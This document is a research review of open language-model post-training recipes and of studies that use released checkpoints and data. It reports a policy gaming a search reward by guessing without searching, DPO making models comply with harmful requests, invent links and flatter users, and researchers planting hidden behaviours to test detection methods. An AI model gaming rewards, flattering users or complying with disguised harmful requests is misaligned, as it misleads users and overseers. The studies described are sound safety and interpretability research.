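| Instruction following | Programs, and an AI judge with a checklist | Instructions across a conversation (Multi-challenge) | 31.1 | 55.8 |
| General agent | Rule-based checks | Customer service for a shop (Tau2-Retail) | 74.0 | 83.8 |
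| Coding agent | Software tests | Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| Search agent | An AI judge with the correct answer | Finding obscure facts online (BrowseComp) | 34.2 | 37.2 |
| RLHF | Reward model | Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 38.6 | 53.0 |

Chang and colleagues ordered the stages partly by difficulty and partly by how easily a policy could game the reward. A reward model that scores open-ended writing is much easier to game than a program that compares a mathematical answer with the correct one. A policy that trains against such a reward model early might keep the resulting bad behavior through every later stage. The team therefore put RLHF last to limit how long the policy trained against it.

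In the search stage, the team initially offered a small bonus for putting the final answer in the required format. The policy quickly learned to collect the bonus by guessing without searching, so the team removed the bonus and required at least two successful tool calls for any positive reward.

Instruction following is an exception to the order, because it uses an AI judge but comes third among the reinforcement learning stages, before two with more reliable rewards. Chang and colleagues saw no serious problems. They argue that the model could already do most of what the judge was checking, which left little to gain from gaming the judge.

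The order is reasonable, but the team did not compare it with others and says only that it worked. It does not protect earlier gains, because every stage changes the same weights. Putting RLHF last also means that any bad habit the policy learns from the reward model remains in the finished model. However, no later stage can reduce the improvement in chat, as later training did with Olmo 3.

### RLHF without new human labels

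The team included RLHF because final answers had grown longer during SFT and the earlier reinforcement learning without becoming more useful, and because no earlier reward had covered whether an answer was harmful or incoherent. They chose reinforcement learning over DPO so that the reward would apply to the policy's own responses.

The reward came from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 version of Skywork-Reward-V2, one of the open reward models described earlier. Because the model is public, other groups could repeat the stage. Human judgement enters this RLHF stage only indirectly, through the annotators who checked some of Skywork's training pairs. The reward model and the policy come from different base models, a mismatch that had led to poor results in the RewardBench 2 experiments. Rufus-Air's chat scores improved anyway, but the team reports no run with a better-matched reward model,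 so it is hard to know whether the mismatch limited the improvement.

Chang and colleagues considered three public preference datasets as sources of prompts. They removed records with missing, empty or otherwise broken responses, then scored the rest with the reward model.

| Dataset | Records left | Average score, chosen | Average score, rejected | Average length, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 53,502 of 84,402 | 17.06 | 12.08 | 1,055 tokens |
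| HelpSteer3 | 29,506 of 38,459 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 439 tokens |
| HH-RLHF | 75,815 of 112,052 | −4.23 | −8.41 | 79 tokens |

HH-RLHF has short responses and negative scores, but reward model scores are comparable only within a prompt, so the table doesn't show which of the three datasets is worst. The quality of the old responses didn't matter, because the team wanted only the prompts.

Chang and colleagues used training runs to decide which datasets to keep. With HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly while the policy got worse at science and at following instructions. The reward model could not consistently score answers to its varied, complex prompts. The team found prompts with many constraints, or that call for tools, unsuitable for the same reason. They don't give a specific reason for dropping Arena Human Preference, though many of its prompts may have had the same problem. HH-RLHF also hurt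 performance, mainly in coding and instruction following, until the team filtered out the broken records.

The final stage used the 75,815 remaining HH-RLHF prompts. The policy wrote new responses and the reward model scored them, so the choices Anthropic's crowdworkers had made in 2022 had no influence on the training. The dataset was useful because its requests were simple enough for the reward model to judge. Many are also attempts to provoke a harmful reply, which probably suited the team's aim of making answers safer.

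To keep answers short, the team reduced the scores of overlong responses, but only when those scores were positive. This rule is somewhat arbitrary because zero has no special meaning for a Bradley–Terry reward model. It would penalize a long response that scored just above zero but not one of the same length that scored just below.

Arena-Hard measures how often an AI judge, here Claude Sonnet 4, prefers a model's answers to those of an early version of GPT-4. On its hard prompts, Rufus-Air's win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1%, compared with 55.0% for GLM-4.5-Air. On creative writing, it rose from 38.6% to 53.0%, the largest gain of the stage, but remained below GLM-4.5-Air's 60.3%. Scores on the other tests the team monitored changed by at most 1.3 points.

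RLHF therefore improved open-ended answers with little loss in other skills. These results don't show why creative writing was so weak beforehand, because the team first measured it just before RLHF. The earlier stages may have damaged it, or SFT may never have taught it well. A reward model trained to recognise good style might close the remaining gap, but the team has not tried one. The team also did no human evaluation, and it watched the reward model's scores on Arena-Hard's prompts during training, so Arena-Hard may not be entirely independent of the team's decisions.

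### Other fully open releases

Rufus-Air starts from an open-weight base model, so it is not fully open by the standard used here. Chang and colleagues present the recipe as their contribution, rather than the finished weights. Several other projects do release the whole process, and the most direct successor to Olmo 3 comes from the chipmaker AMD.

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.8 billion are active for each token. AMD trained the model from scratch but used Dolci data in all three kinds of post-training. Its average score on twelve tests was 71.6 after SFT, 72.7 after DPO and 73.2 at the end of post-training.

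AMD's work is a useful check on delta learning because a different team applied Olmo 3's pairs to a different kind of model. At first, DPO made the model worse. The training software was still adjusting the router to spread tokens evenly among the experts, and by the end the top-ranked expert had changed for 54% of tokens since SFT. With those adjustments switched off, it changed for only 5%, and DPO improved the average score. Coding and science scores rose, but IFEval fell by 4.4 points, almost exactly as much as in the two Olmo experiments.

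Reinforcement learning on checkable instructions then raised IFEval from 77.1 to 84.1, but lowered the AIME 2025 score from 73.2 to 65.2. To keep both skills, the team went back to the DPO model and trained it on its own responses with two teachers. The instruction-following model guided it on instructions, and a frozen copy of the DPO model guided it on everything else. The result scored 83.7 on IFEval and 73.4 on AIME. AMD's list of released checkpoints does not include the instruction-following teacher, which makes it harder to study how that training reduced the model's math performance.

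Apertus, from Switzerland, uses a different order of stages. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares models before and after each stage, lists the stages of the 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 in order as SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the developers released a checkpoint for each stage, the SFT data, the preference pairs and the larger pool of annotated responses from which they built the pairs. Other researchers can use that pool to build different pairs, which a finished preference dataset seldom allows. Users must accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading the weights.

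Hugging Face's SmolLM3 has the shortest recipe, with SFT and DPO but no reinforcement learning. It uses the same kind of preference pairs as Olmo 3.

| Release | Stages after the base model | Released parts | Source of preference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 (2025) | SFT, DPO | Weights, data and code | Model size |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Weights and data for every stage, code, logs | Model size, plus GPT-4.1 for Instruct |
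| Instella-MoE (2026) | SFT, DPO, instruction-following RL, distillation | Weights for the main stages, data mixtures, code, settings | Model size, through Dolci |
| Apertus 1.5 8B (2026) | SFT, RL, DPO, final alignment | Weights for every stage, data, code, preference pairs | Annotated pool of responses |
| Rufus-Air (2026) | SFT, six RL stages, RLHF | Detailed recipe and settings, built on public data | Open reward model |

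Four of these five recipes depend on Qwen 3, which makes them less independent of one another. Qwen 3 models generated the preference pairs for SmolLM3 and Olmo 3, and AMD reused Olmo 3's pairs. Rufus-Air's reward model is built on Qwen 3, and Qwen 3 32B scores chat responses in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. If Qwen 3 has a habit that makes its answers look better than they are, all four models may have learned it, and comparing them with one another would not reveal it. Apertus 1.5 may be a useful comparison if its annotated responses don't also depend on Qwen 3.

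## What researchers have learned from released training stages

When a developer releases a model's weights after every training stage, researchers can compare the model's responses to the same prompts before and after preference training to see which behaviours changed at that stage. If the preference pairs are also public, researchers can look for pairs that might have caused a change, remove or edit them, and train again from the same checkpoint. This retraining is needed to show whether the suspected data caused the change, but not every study includes it.

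### Tracing harmful answers to preference pairs

Goodfire, a company that develops tools for examining the inner workings of neural networks, published *Probe-Based Data Attribution* in 2026. The paper starts with a side effect of DPO in OLMo 2 7B. After SFT, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the plain request but often complied if the user added a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words". The researchers measured this on 120 prompts of the same form from a public collection of chatbot conversations, generating 100 responses to each and using GPT-5-mini as the judge. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model.

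To find the preference pairs responsible, the researchers used the SFT model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. They collected 150 harmful requests that the SFT model refused and the DPO model answered, and ran both responses through the SFT model. For each request, they subtracted the average activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer. The average of these differences gave a direction representing the change from refusing to complying. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs, they then subtracted the average activations for the rejected response from those for the chosen one, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched that direction, from 1 (the same) to −1 (the opposite).

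The same dataset pushed the model to mock a real person and to refuse to criticise a television show. In one pair, with a score of 0.58, the prompt asks for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. The chosen response is the poem, and the rejected one is a refusal. In another pair, near the other end of the range at −0.57, the prompt asks for a sarcastic critique of a children's television show, and the chosen response is the refusal.

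Goodfire retrained the model from the SFT checkpoint on edited versions of the data. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the dataset, cut harmful answers by 63%. Keeping those pairs but swapping their chosen and rejected labels cut harmful answers by 78%, with a small drop in school mathematics performance. Leaving out the four worst of the 20 language models that had written the responses produced the largest reduction, 84%.

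Once the researchers had the direction, ranking the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for a method based on training gradients and $500 for an AI judge. Both alternatives did better at the smallest number of removed pairs that the researchers tested.

This is strong evidence about the cause, because only the data changed, while the starting checkpoint and recipe stayed the same. However, it covers only one behaviour, which the researchers already knew about. After removing the pairs, they tested the model and found no loss in mathematics, instruction following or willingness to answer harmless questions. But the five highest-ranked pairs all contain requests for comic or fictional writing, and none of these tests would show whether the model had become worse at that.

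### Forecasting what preference training will change

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, tried to work in the opposite direction, examining a preference dataset before any training to forecast what DPO would change. They used the Dolci pairs made for Olmo 3 Instruct, but ran most of the experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, which they trained on Dolci with SFT and DPO. They used Olmo 3 only in the tests on harmful requests.

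The researchers' main tool is a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many features. Each feature tends to respond to something recognisable, such as religious texts or the stock phrases of a refusal. The researchers grouped about 65,000 features into 814 clusters that tend to be active together, and sorted the preference pairs into 512 groups by topic. For each combination of cluster and topic group, they measured whether the features appeared more in the chosen or the rejected responses, and compared the result with the rest of the dataset.

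Suppose refusal features score 0.05 on average across the dataset, meaning they appear slightly more often in chosen responses than in rejected ones, but −0.25 among pairs about illicit fiction. The difference is −0.30, so the forecast is that DPO will make the model refuse such requests less often. Subtracting the dataset average is necessary because chosen responses may be longer, which would make features of every kind appear in them more often.

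The forecasts accounted for 90% of the variation in how the feature clusters changed between the SFT and DPO models' responses. Forecasts for particular kinds of prompt accounted for 58%, partly because many of those kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs.

The researchers used the same features to make the forecast and to check it, and they checked it on prompts from Dolci. The 90% figure therefore shows that the model moved towards the chosen responses on familiar prompts in ways the autoencoder could detect, but not how well the method would forecast behaviour on other people's prompts. Goodfire is building the method into a commercial product, and the paper's main text and appendix give different layers of the model as the autoencoder's input.

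The method's more persuasive results are the specific problems it revealed. After DPO, Llama was more likely to help with a dangerous request presented as research for a thriller. It added more links to answers on sensitive subjects, and nearly all of them were invented. It also praised users who proposed nonsensical physics theories, although general tests showed almost no change in its flattery.

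Goodfire's summary of the work, *Predictive Data Debugging*, describes an even stranger group of pairs. The prompts ask for stories in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish. The chosen responses tell the story and the rejected ones politely decline. Developers would be unlikely to test for this. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) presents the fish stories as a change in Olmo, but the paper's measurements of fan fiction come from Llama.

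The way Dolci was built may explain how such pairs got in. Ettinger and colleagues built part of the dataset with delta learning, which labels the larger model's response as preferred over the smaller model's. If the larger model complied and the smaller one refused, the compliant response was preferred without anyone having judged it better. This can't be the whole explanation, because the older OLMo 2 data had the same problem and did not use delta learning.

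### Which corrections worked

Bhalla and colleagues compared several ways to stop a model from learning an unwanted trait. Developers can filter out the pairs that show the trait. They can also add a direction for the trait to the model's activations during training, so that the model has less need to learn it. Or they can add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the trait, in the hope that the model will link the trait to the instruction and not show it otherwise.

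The remaining method, reward shaping, changes the reward to

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · s(x, y)

where s measures how strongly a response shows the trait and λ sets the strength of the correction. In DPO, this amounts to giving a pair a head start when the chosen response shows more of the trait than the rejected one. At the beginning of training, an ordinary pair pushes the policy with a strength of 0.5. With a head start of 2 points, the push falls to 0.12, so the model learns much less from that pair. Reversing the sign strengthens a trait instead.

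To check the methods against a known answer, the researchers rewrote about 5% of the training data so that the responses mentioned goblins. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half its answers to unrelated questions, and all four methods greatly reduced these mentions.

Real problems were harder to correct. The researchers studied refusals of harmful requests in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, including Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3.1 32B. DPO made the models refuse harmful requests less often, but it also made them refuse harmless ones less often, which was an improvement. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones, and it kept much of DPO's improvement on general benchmarks. Adding instructions to the training prompts gave no consistent benefit.

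For the narrower problems, the best correction reduced the behaviour on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for invented links. Filtering questionable fan fiction out of the preference pairs did not stop DPO from making the model more willing to write it. The researchers then found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data, so DPO had probably strengthened behaviour the model had learned in that earlier stage. They could not have discovered this from the preference data alone.

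### Where flattery comes from

The usual explanation for flattery in language models is that people prefer it, so training on their preferences makes models more flattering. Sharma and colleagues found that people and preference models often prefer well-written flattering responses, and the public reward models described earlier often favoured a user's wrong suggestion. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers had widely repeated this explanation but seldom tested whether models were already flattering before preference training.

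Researchers ran three tests on the released checkpoints of SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user disputes it. In the second, the user describes their background and beliefs and asks which of two positions the model supports, so a neutral model would agree with the user about 50% of the time. The third measures habits such as reassuring users and accepting their assumptions when giving advice, partly using Reddit posts where other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. AI judges scored the responses.

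| Test | Model | Base | SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agreeing with opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Flattery in advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
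| | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. In every case, the SFT model's score was already at least 92% of the score after preference training. The largest late increase, 11.7 points for Olmo 3 on opinions, came from RLVR.

The 92% figure understates the importance of the later stages because it counts agreement already present in the base model. Tülu 3's score on opinions rose by 19.9 points between the base model and the end of preference training, and 7.2 of those points (36%) came from preference training. Preference training also raised all three of Olmo 3's scores. The advice results support the paper's conclusion much better, since nearly all of the increase in every model came before preference training.

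Yang and colleagues also looked for the source in the training data. They found a direction in each model's activations that separates agreeing with a user's opinion from disagreeing, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. The average activation was similar for SFT and preference data, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. The four datasets with the strongest activation for each model were all SFT datasets.

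This evidence is weaker than the checkpoint comparison. High-scoring examples often contained words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly measure cheerfulness. Adding it to Olmo 3's activations made the model's answers to 20 open-ended prompts barely more flattering, though subtracting it made them less flattering. Counting examples is also a poor way to compare the stages, because SFT trains a model to imitate a single response, while DPO trains it on the difference between two. In all three models' preference data, the chosen responses scored higher than the rejected ones, so those pairs did favour flattery.

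A bigger problem is that none of the three recipes relies on people to choose between responses; they use model size, an AI judge or both. So the study tests preference training, but not the claim that human preferences cause flattery. Human preferences may also have entered through SFT. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, stronger models that had already been trained on preferences wrote much of the SFT data. If human judgements made those models flattering, Tülu 3 could have learned flattery by imitating them.

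There is fairly good evidence that most flattery in these open recipes appears before preference training. Bhalla and colleagues found much the same in Llama 3.1 8B, but they used Dolci, so the two results are not fully independent. The older explanation could still be right about the first chatbots. A direct test would start from one SFT checkpoint and run DPO twice on the same pairs of responses, once with human labels and once with AI labels. Public releases already include everything needed for this test, except that some datasets lack the second set of labels.

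### Planting a behaviour to see who can find it

The goblin experiment uses a common technique. To test whether a method can uncover hidden behaviour, researchers need a model whose hidden behaviour they already know, so they plant the behaviour themselves, usually by fine-tuning a finished model on examples of it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) suspected that this fine-tuning makes the behaviour unrealistically easy to find, because the extra training concentrates on one subject.

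Researchers trained 61 models with about 1 billion parameters each, based on OLMo 2 and Google's Gemma 3. The behaviours they planted were harmless: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. In some models, they planted the behaviour after all other training, by having the model imitate examples, training it on invented documents, or running DPO. In others, they re-ran OLMo 2's DPO stage with some of the data changed, so that the model learned the behaviour alongside everything else that stage teaches.

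A model that mentions submarines more often is easier to detect, whatever the training method. The researchers therefore adjusted the training until nearly all versions of a model showed the behaviour at about the same rate, within 6 percentage points of the version trained in the original DPO stage. On unrelated prompts, the behaviour appeared only 0.14% of the time on average.

Researchers then tried four interpretability methods to find the hidden behaviour inside the altered model. One uses a second language model trained to answer questions about the altered model's activations. Another exaggerates the difference between the altered model and the original, so that the behaviour may show up in ordinary text. The other two translate activations into the words they make more likely.

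In most cases, how easily a detection method found the behaviour depended heavily on how the researchers had planted it. No training method always made the behaviour easiest or hardest to detect. Models trained within the original DPO stage were often among the hardest, and models that had learned the behaviour by imitating another altered model were usually harder still. A good score on conventionally planted behaviours is therefore weak evidence that a detection method would find one that arose by accident. On this view, Goodfire's work on OLMo 2 is a more realistic test than its goblins, because nobody had planted the harmful compliance.

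The study is limited by its models, which are tiny by current standards, and by the narrow behaviours it examined. The researchers also changed the DPO data differently for each behaviour. For example, they rewrote responses for Italian food but generated new pairs for cakes. Differences between the behaviours may partly reflect those choices. They later found that HelpSteer3, which they had used as unrelated filler data, contained many duplicates.

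### What changes inside the model

A model can give a wrong answer because it lacks the information or because it fails to use information it has. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares these explanations in six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions. The main task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The texts included chat messages by students, articles from a local newspaper and summaries of textbook chapters, each matched with AI-written versions.

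A simple classifier that read the models' activations separated human from AI texts well. The models' own answers did not, and often rated human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. Post-training reduced the models' sensitivity, the distance between a model's average evidence for the two kinds of text, by an average of 0.34 standard deviations. After a drop of that size, a model that had been guessing would rate a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human one only about 41% of the time, down from 50%.

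Post-training also changed how models used background information. If a user says that 80% of the texts come from an AI, the odds that a given text is AI-written should rise from 1:1 to 4:1 before the model reads it. Base models adjusted too little, and most post-trained models adjusted too much.

Two of the models had public checkpoints for each stage, and in both the change occurred during SFT. Someone who compared only the base and finished models might have attributed it to RLHF. To locate the change in the network, the study joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another, and the results pointed to the early layers. It also copied activations between checkpoints for different parts of the prompt. From the middle layers onwards, copying the activations for the question after the text transferred the change, but copying those for the text did not. Post-training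 had mostly altered how the model used its information about the text.

The change is sometimes helpful. Several base models had the information needed to judge whether statements containing "not" were true but did not use it, and post-training corrected their answers.

In another experiment, adding 2,000 correctly labelled newspaper texts to the SFT data improved the model's judgements of newspaper and textbook texts but reversed its judgements of chat messages, so a small amount of accurate data can make a model worse on a related task.

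The results by stage come from only two models, and the chat collection contains just 61 human messages. Other researchers can't repeat the authorship experiments exactly because the texts are private, though the work on negated statements uses public data. In a pilot with closed models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the AI chat messages, identified at most 7% and 14% of their own messages as AI-written. Researchers could observe this failure through the interface, but they couldn't determine whether the models had the information they needed.

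### Differences that ordinary replies hide

Output can also mislead researchers about how training affects a model's matching of a user's dialect. *Answering in the User's Variety* tested ten open model lines at every training stage with the same requests in Standard American English and six other varieties. It scored replies from 0, for no matching, to 1, for replies that differ between varieties as much as the requests do. For British spelling, OLMo 2 7B scored 0.171 as a base model, 0.120 after SFT and 0.058 after DPO. For African American English, the score was already near zero after SFT, so the replies could not show whether DPO treated speakers of that variety differently.

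The researchers therefore measured how much DPO changed the probability of two replies with the same content, one in the user's variety of English and one in Standard English. After they adjusted for how likely each reply had been before DPO, DPO favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten lines. However, they devised this analysis after seeing some of the data. The analysis they had planned in advance showed the same pattern in nine lines, but the result was statistically clear in only two.

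They also re-ran DPO on OLMo 2 1B with extra pairs that rewarded replies in African American English or Singlish. Adding up to 20,000 pairs made no detectable difference. Adding 60,000, a third of the total, increased matching of dialect features that were absent from the extra pairs. The increase was 0.090 in one run and 0.023 to 0.030 in the other three, so a researcher who had retrained only once could have overestimated the average effect by a factor of two. Adding 60,000 pairs also put some dialect features into replies to people who had written in Standard English.

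Repeating an earlier stage needs more detailed records. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tested whether anyone can tell that a model has trained on a particular document. They re-ran mid-training, the last part of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining, with 7,814 documents inserted, each chosen at random from a matched pair. The Allen Institute's own run served as the control because it had used the same data in the same order, apart from the inserted documents.

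Training once on a new document made each of its tokens about 2% more likely on average. Banaei and colleagues then put the trained model and a control through the official SFT, DPO and RLVR stages, and 89% of the average effect remained. The effect is still too small to identify most individual documents. Even with the control for comparison, the simplest test detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a false-alarm rate of 1%. These results come from one small model and a single mid-training run.

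### What each study needed

Researchers could not have done any of these studies with only the developers' finished models. The table lists the main releases each study used and what researchers could have learned from a closed model's interface instead.

| Study | Weights and checkpoints | Training data | Code or recipe | Available through a closed interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire, on OLMo 2 | After SFT and DPO | Preference pairs, with the model that wrote each response | DPO | Harmful answers from the finished model |
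| Bhalla and colleagues | Llama base model; Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 after SFT | SFT data and preference pairs | SFT and DPO | The finished model's behaviour, if someone thought to test it |
| Yang and colleagues | Every stage | SFT data and preference pairs | Recipes, to count the examples seen | Flattery in the finished model |
| Szablewski and colleagues | OLMo 2 1B before and after DPO | Preference pairs and some SFT data | DPO | Only behaviour visible in ordinary replies |
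| *Represented but misread* | Base and finished versions of six models; every stage for two | None for the main comparison | SFT, for the training experiment | Wrong answers, but not their cause |
| *Answering in the User's Variety* | Every stage of ten model lines | Preference pairs | DPO | The style of the finished model's replies |
| Banaei and colleagues | Checkpoint before mid-training, with the optimiser's saved state | Mid-training data in its original order; all post-training data | Mid-training and all later stages | A document's probability, if the interface reports it |

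## What can be concluded from open and from closed models

Most researchers can only send text to a closed model and read the reply. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) set out which scientific conclusions this allows. A closed model puts the user's text through a hidden procedure, which may involve several language models and other software, while an open-weight model lets researchers see the probability it gives to every possible next token. The paper's argument concerns claims that reach beyond a single test, such as the claim that a model is good at arithmetic, which implies that it will still do well tomorrow.

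### Three problems with closed models

The first problem is that one name can refer to different models at different times. On a test of recognising prime numbers, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by as much as 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. An accuracy figure for GPT-4 published in spring could therefore have been badly wrong by summer. Outsiders can no longer repeat the comparison, because both GPT-3.5 versions are gone and OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the March version of GPT-4 as shut down in March 2026. It lists the June version as due to be shut down in October.

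Dated versions reduce this problem. A researcher who requested the June 2023 version of GPT-4 by its full name could keep using it for about three years, long enough for most attempts at replication. But Michaelov and colleagues know of no company that both promises lasting access to old versions and gives credible assurances that they stay the same. Some products also adapt to a user's earlier conversations, so two researchers can get different results on the same day.

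The second problem is working out what produced a reply. Companies add web search, filters and a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's text) to the language model. Anthropic publishes part of the system prompt for its Claude chatbot, but most companies keep theirs hidden. Companies also seldom disclose how the system picks each token from the model's probabilities.

One example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI began withdrawing it after three days. According to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, the company later attributed the problem to a combination of training changes and said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations had made it worse.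 An outsider measuring flattery that weekend would have had little chance of working out how much came from the new weights and how much from the software around them.

The third problem is missing information, especially probabilities. In one test sentence, Marissa forgets her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something instead. Leaves are an unusual filling but would work, while water would not. A model that has learned how objects behave should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water". But if the model only returns its first choice, "clothes", researchers can't see either probability.

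Asking the model which filling makes more sense changes the test, because the model has to answer a question about a sentence. Larger and more heavily fine-tuned models tend to be better at that, so this could make closed models look stronger than they are. Some companies return the probabilities of tokens that the model produced, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, another early model, that gives the probability of a token chosen by the user.

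They summarise what each kind of model can be used for as follows.

| Research goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Producing solutions that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measuring how a model behaves | Only in principle, with a fixed version | Yes |
| Comparing models | Only in principle, with fixed versions and a way to separate the model from the software around it | Yes |
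| Explaining behaviour from a model's outputs | Only in principle, with all three problems solved | Yes |
| Explaining behaviour from a model's internals | No | Sometimes, but it may also take training data or code |

Measuring a closed product is easier than comparing it with an open model, because a researcher may want to measure the product as a whole. If ChatGPT answers 80% of a set of medical questions correctly with the help of web search, that is a fair result for ChatGPT. But if an open model scores lower without web search, it is misleading to conclude that OpenAI's model knows more medicine.

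The last column is slightly too favorable to open-weight models, because without the training data nobody can rule out that a model was trained on the test questions. Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using models with public data and checkpoints where possible. They also want authors to complete a checklist on these problems, and they think reviewers may reject a paper that uses closed models without addressing the problems.

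### What it takes to show that RLHF changed a model

To test whether RLHF made a chatbot more agreeable, researchers need a measure of agreeableness, such as how often the chatbot abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They also need the model from immediately before and immediately after RLHF. Both versions must answer the same questions with the same system prompt and sampling settings, and without filters or memory.

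The base model is a poor substitute for the version just before RLHF, because it has not been through SFT. In the study of flattery described earlier, SmolLM3's advice became more flattering during SFT, not during preference training. A researcher with only the base and final models could easily have attributed the change to preference training.

Even a clean comparison of a model before and after RLHF wouldn't show that people's preferences caused the differences, because the result also depends on the prompts and the reward model. Testing the effect of the preferences would require retraining from the earlier checkpoint several times, with and without changed labels.

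| What the researcher has | The most they can claim |
|---|---|
| Closed chatbot | This product gave way to users this often on these dates |
| Finished open-weight model | This model gives way this often, and others can check |
| Base and finished models | Post-training as a whole made the model more agreeable |
| Checkpoints just before and after RLHF | The RLHF stage made the model more agreeable |
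| Those checkpoints, the preference data and the training code | These preferences made the model more agreeable, if retraining confirms it |

Researchers have mistakenly attributed a closed model's behaviour to RLHF. In November 2022, the AI safety company Conjecture published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, whose original title ended in "due to RLHF". The post described oddly uniform answers from text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's InstructGPT models. For instance, when asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, the model strongly favoured 97.

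OpenAI had trained that model without RLHF, using supervised fine-tuning on examples written by people and on model responses that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* describes discussions of the behaviour with dozens of people over several months, none of whom corrected the mistake. OpenAI had mentioned a "similar but slightly different" method only in a side note to a blog post. RLHF may still have contributed indirectly, since the highly rated responses came from a mix of earlier models and OpenAI did not specify how it had trained them.

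A follow-up, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with PPO. The preference for 97 disappeared, and across several prompts the researchers found no consistent difference in variety between the base model and the trained ones. They first used the wrong base model, and switched after readers told them that both trained models came from a different one. OpenAI's interface did not return every token's probability, so they could only estimate a range for how varied the answers were. A reader then pointed out that OpenAI was withdrawing the correct base model.

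The result was also open to dispute. One experienced user found that text-davinci-003 wrote much more uniform poetry than text-davinci-002, and suggested that measuring variety one token at a time might miss this. A model could word each line in many ways and still give every poem the same cheerful ending. With the weights of all three models, researchers could have tested this suggestion on as many poems as they liked.

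The case for blaming human feedback training is stronger for the flattery of April 2025, because OpenAI could inspect its own training. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't test it because they can't remove the new reward and retrain the model.

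OpenAI's response would also have made a before-and-after study hard to interpret. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would change both its training methods and its system prompts. If flattery then declined, an outsider couldn't tell which change had helped. The name "GPT-4o" also does little to identify the model. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, notes that the version in ChatGPT had already had five major updates.

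### How researchers use open and closed models

In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) studied how researchers use open and closed models. They work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. They reviewed about 550 papers that mentioned any of eight families of open-weight models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, starting with the most cited papers. Of these, 258 used a model in a way that required its weights. For comparison, they examined 137 papers that used closed models, nearly all of them GPT-4 or Claude 3.

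They identified eight kinds of use. Many papers involved more than one, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Use | Does it require weights? | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Mostly | 67% |
| Examining a model's internals | Mostly | 27% |
| Compressing a model so that it runs on less hardware | Yes | 27% |
| Other changes to a model | Yes | 16% |
| Continued pretraining on large amounts of text | Yes | 8% |
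| Combining models | Yes | 8% |
| Testing models on different hardware | Yes | 1% |
| Prompting | No | Not counted |

These shares don't show how common each use is in all research, because Miller and colleagues left out papers that only prompted an open model. The count of five uses that always require weights also depends on how they defined the categories. For instance, they could have counted compression as another way of changing a model.

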